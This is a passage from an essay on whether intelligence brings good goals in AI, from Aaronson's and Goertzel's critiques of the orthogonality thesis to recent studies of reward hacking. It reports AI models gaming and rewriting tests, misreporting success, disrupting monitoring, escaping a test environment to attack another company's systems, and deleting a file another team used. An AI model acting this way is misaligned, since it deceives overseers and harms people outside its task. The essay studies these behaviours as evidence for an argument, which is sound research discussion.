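In *Why am I not terrified of AI?*, written while he was working on AI safety at OpenAI, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson rejected what he called the practically relevant version of the orthogonality thesis. He accepted that a superintelligence might care only about paperclips, just as some people with IQs of 180 care mostly about heroin. But he thought that when intelligence and goals are so unrelated, somebody or something has usually made an effort to separate them. He called his own view the "Pretty Large Angle Thesis".

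The joke has a precise meaning, because a correlation can be treated as the cosine of an angle. At 90 degrees ("orthogonal"), the correlation between intelligence and good goals is zero. At 80 degrees it is 0.17, so intelligence accounts for about 3 per cent (0.17²) of the variation in goals. At 60 degrees it is 0.5, and intelligence accounts for 25 per cent.

Aaronson was therefore disputing a claim about what usually happens, while Bostrom's thesis is about which combinations of intelligence and goals are possible, so both could be right. Even a fairly strong correlation between intelligence and morality leaves room for exceptions, and if the first superintelligence is an exception and has no rivals, it may be enough to cause a catastrophe.

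His evidence came from history. He argued that education has improved people's goals as well as their ability to achieve them, and credited it with helping to end slavery and emancipate women. He also described the Second World War as a huge test of the orthogonality thesis, and said the more moral side won partly because it attracted the more thoughtful scientists. But that side included Stalin's Soviet Union and had far more oil and steel. The argument about education is better, but its examples are all human, and education can widen people's sympathies because they have some to begin with.

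Aaronson also doubted that powerful AIs would single-mindedly pursue one goal. He said ChatGPT's goal could be to help people, to predict the next word, both or neither, depending on how one describes it. If a future AI's goals included the pursuit of wisdom, he was "just enough of a moral realist" to think that it would not take the iron from our blood to make paperclips. This hope depends on somebody giving the AI that goal. But an AI that learns from human writing might pick up some human values that nobody deliberately put there, which casts some doubt on the default claim.

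Aaronson put the probability that the race to build generative AI would play a central part in human extinction at about 2 per cent, and gave a similar or higher probability that it would play a central part in saving humanity. He has since moved towards the pessimists. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a post named after Yudkowsky and Soares's book, he wrote that he had failed to see as far ahead as they did, and that the least he could do was update his views. He was about to debate the orthogonality thesis with Soares, so he had presumably not conceded it.

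### Goertzel's three-headed chicken

In *Superintelligence*, a long review of the books by Bostrom and Yudkowsky, Goertzel (2015) focused on the words "in principle" in Bostrom's statement of the orthogonality thesis. He wrote that, according to classical thermodynamics, a person's head could in principle reassemble itself into a robotic three-headed chicken with a passion for the writings of Chairman Mao. Nobody worries about this, because it is so unlikely. He wanted to know which goals very intelligent minds would actually have.

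Goertzel complained that the institute's staff kept talking about a "random mind" drawn from the space of all possible minds. He argued that a mind people design and teach is not random, and neither are its descendants, because they will develop from a particular starting point and be shaped by their dealings with people and the world. He also thought Bostrom had failed to distinguish "danger is possible" from "doom is the default". In Goertzel's reading, Bostrom's chapter "Is the default outcome doom?" showed only that nobody could rule doom out.

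This is a good objection to any argument that simply counts possible goals, but it does not establish that real AIs will have good ones. Developers who aim for good goals are not picking at random, but they may still fail every time. Yudkowsky and Soares now rely on their claim that training can't separate the intended goal from others that lead to the same behaviour. Anyone who takes Goertzel's advice to look at real AIs has to examine that claim.

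Goertzel tended to agree that an AI with human-friendly goals would probably lose them if people let it modify itself freely, and he partly agreed that its new goals would have little to do with human values. He was much less convinced that this would end the human race. He thought such minds might go elsewhere and leave people alone, as Billy Brown had suggested in 1999.

He also doubted instrumental convergence, and compared it to a dog's assumption that all future super-dogs will want meat, sex and a run in the fields. He argued that in a struggle between powerful AIs, the winners might be those that did not care about preserving their goals and simply built the strongest successors they could. If he is right, an AI's goals are less stable than Omohundro thought. But a contest that rewards only strength does not seem to favour AIs that accommodate people.

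He suggested that researchers could use weaker AIs to investigate when a machine that seems benevolent turns on its makers. By 2025 they had AIs capable enough for roughly this kind of experiment.

### Training a model to cheat

Today's language models can discuss right and wrong, so researchers can compare what a model describes as right with what it does. Most of the evidence concerns "reward hacking", in which an AI earns a high score by cheating. For example, a model might rewrite the tests for a program it wrote so that they always pass.

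In *The State of Reward Hacking in AI*, a survey for MIRI, Joseph Rogero (2026) describes an Anthropic experiment on whether this habit leads to other bad behaviour. The researchers gave a model documents about ways to cheat, then trained it on the kind of coding tasks the company used. Once more than 2 per cent of its attempts succeeded by cheating, its scores for bad behaviour rose on all six of the researchers' other tests. It became much more likely to deceive people, disrupt monitoring and sabotage safety research, although nobody had trained it to. Further training with human feedback removed this behaviour from casual chats but not from more complex tasks.

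The model presumably knew as much about right and wrong after this training as before, but it behaved worse in general. This is evidence against the idea that moral knowledge determines how a mind behaves.

But the experiment also gives optimists some support. Learning one vice seemed to bring others with it, so learning one virtue might do the same, much as Hibbard hoped when he argued that simple values grow into rich ones. The researchers also found a way to weaken the link between vices. When they told the model during training that cheating was acceptable, learning to cheat harmed the rest of its behaviour much less. Rogero notes that nobody fully understands why this works and that it has gaps. A natural guess is that the model had learned from human writing that people who break one rule tend to break others. If so, the link comes from humans, and a mind with a different origin need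 not have it.

A model's conduct can change without any training. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Sumer Vaid (2026) ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents based on six leading models. Agents working in teams could see a shared record of their teammates' submissions. Of those that saw a teammate's cheat labelled "accepted", 94 per cent cheated too, though agents rarely cheated when working alone. Most agents copied a cheat even when it was labelled "rejected".

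Vaid then gave agents a new problem and an empty record. Among those who had earlier seen an accepted cheat, 70 per cent cheated again, compared with 32 per cent of those who had seen an empty record. The models in the two groups were equally intelligent and had the same moral knowledge, so the 38-point difference must come from what they had seen. An internalist could reply that the example changed the agents' opinion of what the task allowed. That is plausible for the accepted cheats but less so for the rejected ones.

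### Knowing that it is cheating

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, came closer to separating knowledge from conduct. Its *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* (July 2026) describes hacking tasks with clear limits on what models could attack. AISI tested five models, with 475 runs each, according to Cloud Security Alliance's *Every Frontier Model Cheated* (2026). Another AI checked the records for attempts to break the rules. All five models made such attempts, and the true rates may be higher than measured because the checker could miss some.

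One task was impossible because of a setup error. The model working on it wrote a program on an outside internet service and used it to try to get into AISI's systems, which set off a security alarm.

When the researchers asked the models about their cheating afterwards, the models called it wrong less than half the time. Some may have misunderstood the rules, and a believer in moral convergence can hope that smarter models will understand them better. But some models considered in their written reasoning whether an action would be cheating and then went ahead, which looks more like a failure to act on a moral judgment than a misunderstanding of the rules.

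An internalist can answer, as with the wallet, that the model does not truly judge cheating wrong, or that a stronger inclination overrides its judgement. *Principled interpretability of reward hacking* describes an experiment that fits the second answer. Three leading models played noughts and crosses and chess against a computer, and they cheated less when they had a workable honest option. Neither answer is very reassuring, because in both cases knowing the rule did not reliably produce good behaviour.

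Instructions do not reliably help either. Rogero reproduces 2025 results from the evaluation group METR, which found that a model cheated in 80 per cent of attempts at a task. Adding "Please do not cheat" to the prompt left the rate at 80 per cent. Asking the model to use only methods that the task's designer probably intended raised it to 95 per cent, while appealing to the needs of Alzheimer's research lowered it to 70. Researchers from OpenAI and Apollo Research found that when a person's instructions conflicted with what the automatic grader would reward, OpenAI's o3 model strongly favoured the grader, increasingly so as its training went on.

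These are artificial tests, but Selena Zhang and her colleagues at the research organisation Transluce found the same conduct in ordinary work. For *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (2026), they examined 8,600 real sessions in which AI agents wrote software. About 2 per cent of the sessions contained a severe case of misreporting success, and about 2 per cent contained a severe case of evading oversight. Some agents reasoned that they should not disable a test and then quietly disabled it. One deleted a test that it had failed to convert, then announced that it had converted the set.

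In July 2026 a group of OpenAI's agents broke out of a test environment and attacked the AI company Hugging Face. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, reports that roughly 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages on a bulletin board they were not supposed to have. The agents seem to have been aiming only for a better score on a test of hacking ability. Controlling other people's computers helped with that goal, so they pursued it, as the argument for instrumental convergence predicts. The incident is evidence that present methods can produce this behaviour, but much weaker evidence about a superintelligence's final goals, since a model may cheat on tests without having any long-term goals.

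### Do more capable models behave better?

If intelligence brought morality, more capable models should cheat less. Rogero, who works for the institute that Yudkowsky founded, reports mixed results. Two studies found that more capable models generally cheat more, though OpenAI's GPT models were an exception in one and Anthropic's Claude models in the other. Another study found that more capable models cheat less. AISI saw no clear trend and concluded that the details of a model's training strongly influence its behaviour.

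The newest figures look better for the optimists. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the security company Gray Swan launched in December 2026, compares how often 20 models cheat on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. In one scenario, an agent asked to free up storage space deleted a large file that another team was still using.

| Model | Share of runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | 0.8% |
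| Claude Opus 5.5 (Anthropic) | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon (Google) | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 (Anthropic) | 14.1% |
| Grok 4.7 (xAI) | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash (Google) | 62.8% |

Some of the most capable models cheat least, and Claude Opus 5.5 cheats less than the earlier Opus 5. The individual scores are uncertain (Faisal gives a range of 1.2 to 7.8 per cent for Opus 5.5), but the gap between the top and bottom of the table is far too large to be due to chance.

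But companies deliberately train their models not to cheat, and some do it better than others. Suppose that such training cuts cheating from 40 per cent to 5 per cent, however intelligent the model is. If all the leading models but only half the weaker ones have had this training, the leaders will average 5 per cent and the others 22.5 per cent. Intelligence would then appear to reduce cheating even though it had no effect. Training could also hide a tendency for more intelligent models to cheat more.

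A fairer test would compare weaker and stronger models before any safety training, or after exactly the same training. Even then, if the stronger models' values were more alike, this might be because they had all learned from much the same human writing. To support the old belief, researchers would need to find that models with different starting values moved towards the same good values as they became more capable, without anyone training them to do so.

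Optimists can still hold a more modest view, close to Bostrom's of December 1998. A more intelligent model may understand better what its trainers want, so the same amount of safety training would work better on it. Gray Swan's results are compatible with this. If so, good behaviour could become easier to produce as models improve, and the default claim would be too pessimistic. But people would still have to provide the training, and a model that understands its trainers better can also behave well just to satisfy them.

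Reviewers of the leading companies do not yet rely on the models' values. METR's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, October 2026) examined the company's claim that its models posed a low risk of catastrophic harm. The reviewers' best guess was that the claim was right, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough, and less because of safeguards or alignment training. They called their review relatively lightweight and based it only on the company's internal report. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists as a limitation that a model's abilities and tendencies might change suddenly with scale. On METR's reasoning, each improvement in the models weakens the main reason for thinking them safe, whereas reviewers could worry less as models improved if morality came with intelligence.
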